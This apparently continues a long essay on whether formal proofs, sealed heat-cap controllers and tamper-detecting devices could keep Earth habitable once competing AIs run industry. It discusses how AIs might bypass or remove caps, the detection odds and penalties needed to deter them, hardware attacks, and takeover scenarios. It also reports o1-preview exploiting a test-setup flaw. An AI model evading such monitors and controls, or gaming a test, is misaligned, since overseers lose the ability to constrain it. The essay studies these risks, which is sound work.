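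In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a neural network that had learned to add numbers. Researchers automatically converted its method into Python code, then used Dafny, a language for verifying programs, to prove that the method adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training examples.

### What a proof about a heat cap guarantees

Suppose a one-day licence lets a power plant under the 3,000-megawatt cap release A = 72,000 megawatt-hours of heat. A controller keeps a counter, C, of the allowance that remains. Before the plant releases an amount h, the controller checks that h is no larger than C, and then subtracts h from C. If R is the total released so far, the specification is

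R ≤ A

At the start, R is zero and C equals A, so R + C = A. Each release adds h to R and takes h from C, so the sum never changes. C can't fall below zero, because the controller rejects any h larger than C. R can therefore never exceed A.

This proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including ones no tester would think of, so an AI could not find one that breaks the rule, however long it tried.

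But the specification allows h to be negative. If a faulty meter reported −500, the controller would add 500 to the remaining allowance. The proof would still hold, because R would also fall by 500, but R would no longer equal the heat the plant had released. The designers could fix this by requiring h to be at least zero. They would also want h to match the heat leaving the plant, but they can't prove that from the program alone, because it depends on the meter and the pipes.

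### Tamper detection and self-erasure

Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs about the hardware too. They suggest giving a device sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A formal rule would determine when the device warns others of an attack and when it erases its secrets. Ideally, designers would prove that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. They present this as a research problem rather than a finished design.

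Erasing a device's cryptographic keys prevents an intruder from using it to sign false statements. Some devices, like flexHEG chips, could also disable themselves, and others could destroy dangerous chemicals. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, so a network of devices would have to survive losing some of them. They also warn that attackers could trigger the self-destruction to shut a system down.

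Erasing keys would stop a chip that needs them to run, but a turbine could keep running with a replacement controller. Erasing a turbine's keys would matter only if others refused to deal with a plant that couldn't sign a valid certificate.

### When the machine differs from the model

A proof applies to a mathematical description of a device, and the real device may behave differently. In 2006, the programmer Joshua Bloch reported a bug in a standard method for searching sorted lists, although a well-known textbook had proved the method correct. The bug had been in the Java programming language's library for about nine years. The proof assumed that numbers could be any size, but on a real computer, adding two very large numbers can give a negative result.

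Physical effects can also make a proof's assumptions false. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change data in neighbouring rows. A proof that a program never writes to those rows would still be correct, but the data in them could change anyway.

Proofs remove some kinds of error. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington reported finding 16 bugs in a study of three networked computer systems whose central parts had formal proofs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the code that connected the proven parts to everything else, and none were in the proven protocols. An attacker would therefore have fewer places to look for a weakness, but would still have some.

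Goldhaber and Omohundro imagined in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024) that from 2025 AI tools could rewrite the world's software with proofs, rapidly eliminating its vulnerabilities. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security evaluations. Protections for a habitable Earth that depend on software without proofs therefore probably wouldn't hold for long against capable AIs.

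*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes another objection, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof may stop holding when physicists revise their theories. The usual reply is that existing theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions. Experiments have tested them up to energies of about 100 billion electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten, so an AI would have great difficulty using unknown physics to open a lock.

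That answers the worry about new laws well, but engineers calculate the behaviour of a steel enclosure from approximations, not from quantum theory, and they leave out effects they consider too small to matter. An attacker needs only a known effect that the designers left out, like the one in the memory chips. Engineering rules also tend to be written for honest builders. A bridge that satisfies every design rule almost always stands, partly because its builders want it to, but an AI that wanted a bridge to fall could search for a design that satisfied the rules and still collapsed.

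Omohundro answers that designers should specify a class of adversaries and prove that none of them can break the system. Designers might assume that an attacker has only certain tools and a limited amount of energy. This makes a proof possible, but designers can't be sure that an AI more capable than they are belongs to the class they chose.

Goldhaber and Omohundro propose a modest test, which is to build a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. A commenter on their proposal offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that by the end of 2026 nobody would have tried to build such a lock or the attempt would have failed. The commenter supported the research but had declined to co-author a major paper on it because they disagreed with the paper's central claims. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly likes formal verification but thinks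 many papers claim far too much for it.

People also have to trust the proof checker. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) argues that checking each verifier with another one leads to infinite regress, and warns against treating "provable safety" as a 100% guarantee. A checker of a few hundred lines largely solves this problem for software, because people can read it and write several independent versions. But the checker runs on a chip, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides one extra capacitor in a chip's circuits. Running a rarely used instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it gives an attacker access. They propose making chips easier to inspect and protecting the factories that make them.

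### How could anyone specify "habitable"?

"Keep Earth habitable" is hard to write as a precise requirement, unlike a limit of 3,000 megawatts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a safety guarantee would need. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, though the proof holds only relative to the world model.

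A world model for one plant's heat cap can describe just the plant, but one for Earth's temperature must include the atmosphere, the oceans and every other machine that gives off heat. The climate's exact sensitivity is also unknown. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the likely warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4 degrees. With that range, the rough conversion that gave 1.8 degrees for 1,200 terawatts of waste heat gives 1.5 to 2.4 degrees. Designers can allow for this kind of uncertainty by choosing a lower limit. Keeping warming below 1.8 degrees across the whole range would require a limit of about 900 terawatts.

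Poisons are much harder to cover this way. Proving that a new chemical is harmless would require the world model to predict what the chemical does inside people over many years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell, and a human body has trillions of more complicated cells.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people needn't wait for a formal definition of "don't harm humans", because proofs of simpler properties, such as the security of a computer, would be very useful. For habitability, the simpler properties are limits on heat, carbon dioxide and land, but an economy could obey all three and still poison the water. A stricter specification could let factories release only substances that people had already tested. This would prevent much of that harm, but it would also block many useful new products, which would give factory owners another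 reason to remove the specification.

### What would a proof about every machine require?

Even a perfect proof about a heat cap would cover only plants fitted with the cap, so it would not stop an AI from bypassing the cap by building plants without it. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the limits that compliant hardware places on software to the laws of physics, but unlike physical laws, those limits don't apply to machines built without that hardware.

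Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument about software. Even if developers prove that one AI is safe, someone else could independently create an equally capable AI without the safety properties and distribute it widely. The proof would still be correct, but it would no longer protect the world. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is chips that won't run unproven programs. But someone could make chips without that restriction, so chip factories would have to block their production, and the companies that equip those factories would need a similar restriction. The chain eventually reaches ore, sand and sunlight, which have no built-in restrictions.

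To close the gap, a proof would have to cover every machine on Earth. It could work step by step, like the proof about the counter, from two premises:

1. Every machine that exists today has the protection.
2. Every new machine will have it too.

A compliant factory might be able to prove that its own products satisfy the second premise. But people can make machines with hand tools and scrap metal, as Gingery showed, so the premise must cover their workshops too. The first premise is about the whole world, so someone would have to search the world to confirm it.

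A less ambitious proof could allow some unprotected equipment and limit how large it grows. Suppose an unprotected line starts at size u and doubles every d years, and people always find and close such a line within τ years. It can then never exceed

u × 2^(τ/d)

With a starting size of one gigawatt, a doubling time of one year and a two-year search, the limit is four gigawatts. Doubling every month is the slow end of Binder's range for fast solar production. At that rate, the same formula would give about 17,000 terawatts, far above the 1% mark. In practice the line would run short of land or materials before reaching that size, but the search would still have come much too late.

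The value of τ depends on inspectors and on whether anyone can close a plant whose owner resists, so a proof that relies on this formula still assumes continued enforcement.

In the comments on the proposal he made with Goldhaber, Omohundro describes a possible future in which provable infrastructure includes manufacturing and data centres. He thinks people could then set an absolute limit on the world's total computing power, but he adds that everything depends on how the world gets there from here.

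### Does any physical law limit the total?

Physical laws limit how much heat some kinds of economy can produce, but the limit is higher than people could survive. An economy that ran entirely on solar panels on Earth's surface could never absorb more sunlight than reaches the planet. If Earth reflected no light, it would absorb about 43% more than today and warm by about 27 degrees, not counting feedbacks. Panels couldn't quite achieve this, because clouds reflect much of the light before it gets to the surface. But Balbi and Lingam estimate that about 12 degrees of warming would be enough to make large regions unlivable.

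Nuclear power doesn't have even this limit. If engineers could make fusion reactors that run on deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, the deuterium in seawater could supply 1,200 terawatts for hundreds of millions of years. Solar panels in orbit could also collect sunlight that would otherwise miss Earth and send the energy down.

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. This limits how much computing an economy can do per joule, but not how many joules it uses.

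Rising temperatures would eventually stop machines too, but not soon enough to protect people. Manufacturers rate many industrial chips for use at up to 85 °C, while a few hours in humid air at 35 °C can kill a healthy person.

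## Would competing AIs maintain the protections or remove them?

Once people can no longer insist on a heat cap, AIs will decide whether to keep it. They might keep it because they care about people, because it also limits their rivals, or because a ruined Earth would damage their own equipment. But they would also have a reason to remove it, because a cap slows down any AI that obeys it.

### Why restraint is hard to keep up

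Binder doubts that governments could hold back an automated economy for long. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to the next state. If the United States gave them up, China would soon have far more industry. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting, and the rewards for starting would keep growing. "Someone would say yes," he writes. In an economy that doubles every year, a country that starts two years late has a quarter of its rival's production.

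Binder is writing about human governments, but the same pressure would act on any rivals that lose by falling behind. A carbon limit, for example, would slow growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, at the costs expected in 2030, an automated economy could grow at a rate of 0.79 a year on fossil fuels, but only 0.50 on nuclear power or 0.45 on solar power and batteries. If two economies started at the same size, the one burning fossil fuels would be twice as large as the solar one after two years. Its lead would then grow more slowly as oil and gas ran short. If extracting them took five times as much equipment, its growth rate would fall to 0.58. An economy that had reached its limit under a heat cap could not grow on Earth at all.

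*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* models a similar race between households. Each saves more to own a larger share of future AI labour, which could push interest rates to 10–16%, but none gets ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each household gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if none did. AIs that removed their heat caps would face such a dilemma only if they lost something when Earth became uninhabitable.

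### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Some people expect superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much energy and material elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Suppose AIs surround the Sun with solar collectors. If R is Earth's radius and D its distance from the Sun, a gap that lets Earth keep its sunlight would cost them this share of their energy:

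πR²/4πD² = R²/4D² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. He could easily afford to spend $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to spend it on something he doesn't care about. Yudkowsky argues that AIs indifferent to people would likewise refuse to give up even this tiny share.

People might hope to buy the sunlight instead. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trade cuts the work needed from 26 hours to 25 in one country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the example assumes that the less productive country keeps its land. Horses could still work after engines arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Similarly, AIs would do better to take Earth's sunlight if they could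 produce more with it than people could offer in return.

Yudkowsky also expects AIs to be ambitious, because a company whose AI settled for a single solar panel would build a different AI. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model used a mistake in the test setup to start a new copy of the program, which gave it the answer. This shows persistence at a task people had set, but it is little evidence of whether a future AI would care about people.

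His conclusion holds for completely indifferent AIs, and he accepts that an AI that cared about people could easily spare the sunlight. But his figure understates how much a heat cap would restrict an economy. An economy would reach a cap of 1,200 terawatts long before anyone could surround the Sun, while most of its industry was still on Earth, so the cap would then limit nearly all of its growth.

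### Would a little concern be enough?

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He added that people who had built one superintelligent AI could build another, and that an AI might find it easier to kill them than to watch them. A commenter replied that several AI police for every person would still take very few resources.

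The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that Soares had not asked how much the AI would gain. Christiano thinks pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth are a more likely danger than a shell around the Sun. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AIs by closer to a month than a year and use between a billionth and a trillionth of their resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about. An AI might therefore protect Earth even if it cared about people only slightly.

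We can roughly check that guess against the expansion of the universe. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that expansion puts about one five-billionth of the galaxies we could reach out of range each year. At that rate, a month's delay would lose us about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

But a month matters much more to an AI with rivals. If the economy doubles every year, a rival that is a month ahead is 6% larger. If it doubles every ten days, the rival is eight times as large. Christiano also argues that moving a few days faster hardly increases what AIs can have in total, but can give one of them a much larger share. He considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

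Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for there to be long fights over resources. The winner could then wait a month, but it would still need a reason to. He thinks an AI might well care a little about something resembling people, but might replace people with a version it liked better. An AI could also keep people alive in a way that used fewer resources and left Earth unprotected. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need only 800 gigawatts. Growing their food would take much more energy, but an AI might still prefer to house people in sealed buildings rather than limit its industry across the planet.

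Neither side has much evidence about what such AIs would want. Christiano himself estimated about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths.

### Two AIs with heat caps

A made-up example shows how much competing AIs would need to value a habitable Earth to keep their heat caps. Suppose two AIs each produce 100 units of output while both keep their caps. If one removes its cap, it produces 110 and the other falls to 95. If both remove them, each produces 105. Earth stays habitable only if both keep their caps, and each AI values a habitable Earth as much as *v* units of its own output.

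| Value of *v* | What the AIs want | What devices could do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Both prefer to remove the caps | Delay the removal |
| 5 to 10 | Both prefer to keep the caps, but each gains by removing only its own | Prevent removal, or reveal it so that someone can punish it |
| Above 10 | Each will keep its cap if it is sure the other will | Prove that the other cap still works |

An AI willing to spend only a billionth of its output on people would fall well within the first row. That much concern would be enough to save Earth if the AI had no rivals, but not in this race. Both AIs in the first row gain when both caps are removed, so they face no dilemma. The AIs in the second row do face a prisoner's dilemma, which devices could help them escape.

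AIs might also want the devices for reasons unrelated to people. They could use sealed monitors to check one another for weapons, or agree on a heat limit to protect their computers. But they would choose limits that suited them. By Balbi and Lingam's equation, 88,000 terawatts would warm the planet by 42 degrees. AIs that wanted only to avoid that much warming could keep the same sensors and sealed controllers but set the total limit just under 88,000 terawatts instead of at 1,200.

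### What harms machines as well as people

AIs would have a selfish reason to protect Earth if their machines needed the same conditions as people. They share only some of them.

| Condition | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | A few hours in humid air at 35 °C can kill | Many industrial chips can run at 85 °C |
| Oxygen | Most people lose consciousness if it falls below about 10% of the air, from the normal 21% | Engines that burn fuel need it, but electric motors and chips don't |
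| Carbon dioxide | Immediately dangerous at 4% of the air | Almost no direct harm |
| Hydrogen sulphide | US guidelines let workers breathe 10 parts per million for ten minutes | Can corrode electronics above about 3 parts per billion |
| Smoke and dust that block sunlight | Crops fail | Solar panels produce less power |

Some electronics are far more sensitive to hydrogen sulphide than people are, so AIs would have a reason to limit it. But they could filter the air in their data centres instead. Smoke and dust are harder to avoid because they block sunlight, and AIs couldn't filter the air above millions of solar panels. If their economy ran on solar power, they would want clear skies, at least until they found another source of energy.

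Heat gives AIs much less reason for restraint. An economy that doubled its heat output from 10,400 to 20,800 terawatts would raise the warming from 6 degrees to nearly 12, the level at which large regions become unlivable for people. If its machines lost output as quickly as gas turbines do in warmer air, the warming would reduce its output by 3–6%, so it would still produce almost twice as much as before.

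### When would a penalty be enough?

Another way to keep the caps in place is to punish anyone who removes them. As with a threat to destroy power plants, the penalty multiplied by its probability, p, must exceed the gain, but here p is the chance that someone detects the removal. If removal raises output by 10% and someone detects it half the time, the penalty must exceed 20% of output. If someone detects it one time in ten, the penalty must exceed the AI's entire output.

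Growth makes deterrence harder, because the gain compounds until someone notices. Suppose an AI that cheats becomes R times as large as it would have been if it had obeyed. Nobody can take more from it than everything it has, and even that penalty deters cheating only if

p > 1 − 1/R

A 9% chance of being caught and losing everything would be enough to deter an AI from cheating for a 10% gain. If cheating would double the AI's size, as happened in two years to the economy burning fossil fuels, the chance would have to be at least 50%. If the AI would grow to five times its size, the chance would have to be at least 80%.

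People can't impose these penalties if they have already lost control, but other AIs could refuse to trade with a violator. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. But substitutes for those chemicals were available, and the countries needed trade. A firm in Critch's production web could get everything it needed from other violators.

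Other AIs could also seize or destroy the violator's plants, but each would have to use resources and take risks to fight. AIs that don't care about people would have no reason to start a fight over harm that affects only people. Waiting would make the fight harder, because the violator would keep growing.

### An institution that could last a million years

One power might become strong enough to punish anyone. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that such a power could preserve a rule for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that AIs can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. To preserve a rule that long, an institution run by such AIs would need an accurate record of its goals, AIs that stay loyal to those goals, and enough strength to defend itself.

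Keeping an accurate record is the easiest part. The institution could store many copies of its goals and correct any copy that differed from the majority. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of corruption before the next check, a majority of five copies would be corrupt about once in 100,000 checks. With 11 copies, that would happen less than once in two billion checks. The institution could spread the copies around the world so that no local disaster could destroy them all.

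Loyalty is less certain, because AIs have to learn about a changing world and what they learn could alter their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting working AIs to a version the institution has tested. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, describe the problem differently to each and compare their answers. Other AIs could supervise the ones doing long research projects. An institution that greatly feared change could halt progress in philosophy and technology.

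These methods would suit a heat cap, which is only a number, but they could also preserve vaguer rules. A sealed controller can't judge whether a new chemical makes Earth less habitable, but an AI that had learned in detail what the institution's founders meant by "habitable" could try. The institution could keep the original version of that AI for as long as it needed advice.

Finally, the institution would need military and economic power that no rival could challenge. It would use this power to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing institution, or from escaping into space to build such an institution there. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would have the resources to watch for these threats, since it could run far more loyal AIs than there were people or disloyal AIs.

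The paper claims only that such an institution is possible, not that anyone is likely to build it. It expresses more confidence about storing goals than about keeping AIs loyal, and people must first learn to build AIs that share the intended goals. A dominant institution may find this easier, because it could use slower, carefully checked AIs and ban more dangerous competitors. If people fail to solve the problem in time, misaligned AIs would probably rule instead, according to the paper. An institution this stable could also preserve a bad rule, such as a heat cap that left people poor for no good reason.

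This would preserve a heat cap by ending the competition that threatens it. The controllers wouldn't need to last. The institution could replace every one of them each year for a million years, and the cap would still hold because a maintainer with the same goals would reinstall it each time. If the maintainer disappeared or its goals changed, the newest controllers would protect people only until AIs rebuilt the plants.

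A maintainer might not need to dominate everyone if defence became much easier than attack. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that whoever first held a star system could then keep it indefinitely. An AI that cared about people could similarly hold Earth while others expanded into space. But if several AIs already shared Earth, strong defences would also protect any that broke the rule.

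### What devices give a willing maintainer

A maintainer that wanted to protect Earth could send AI inspectors to every plant, even without built-in devices. But devices would let a weaker maintainer enforce the same rule. If tamper-evident seals raised the chance of detecting a removed cap from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter a 10% gain in output would fall from 100% of the violator's output to 20%.

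Devices also slow removal, which gives inspectors more chances to notice it. Suppose someone is replacing the controllers across a group of plants, and each monthly inspection has an independent 30% chance of discovering this. If the work takes one month, inspectors will probably miss it. If sealed controllers stretch the work to six months, the chance of discovery rises to 88%. Inspectors still have to discover the work before too many uncapped plants are running, so the delay helps much less in an economy that doubles every ten days.

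A device also makes the limit the default. Without one, a maintainer's standards could slip a little with each new turbine design until the limit was gone, without anyone deciding to abandon it. If every turbine needs a sealed controller with a cap of 3,000 megawatts, anyone who wants 3,100 has to either break a seal or ask the keyholders to sign a new rule. The maintainer could then show the request to a fresh copy of its original AI, which would not have grown used to earlier exceptions.
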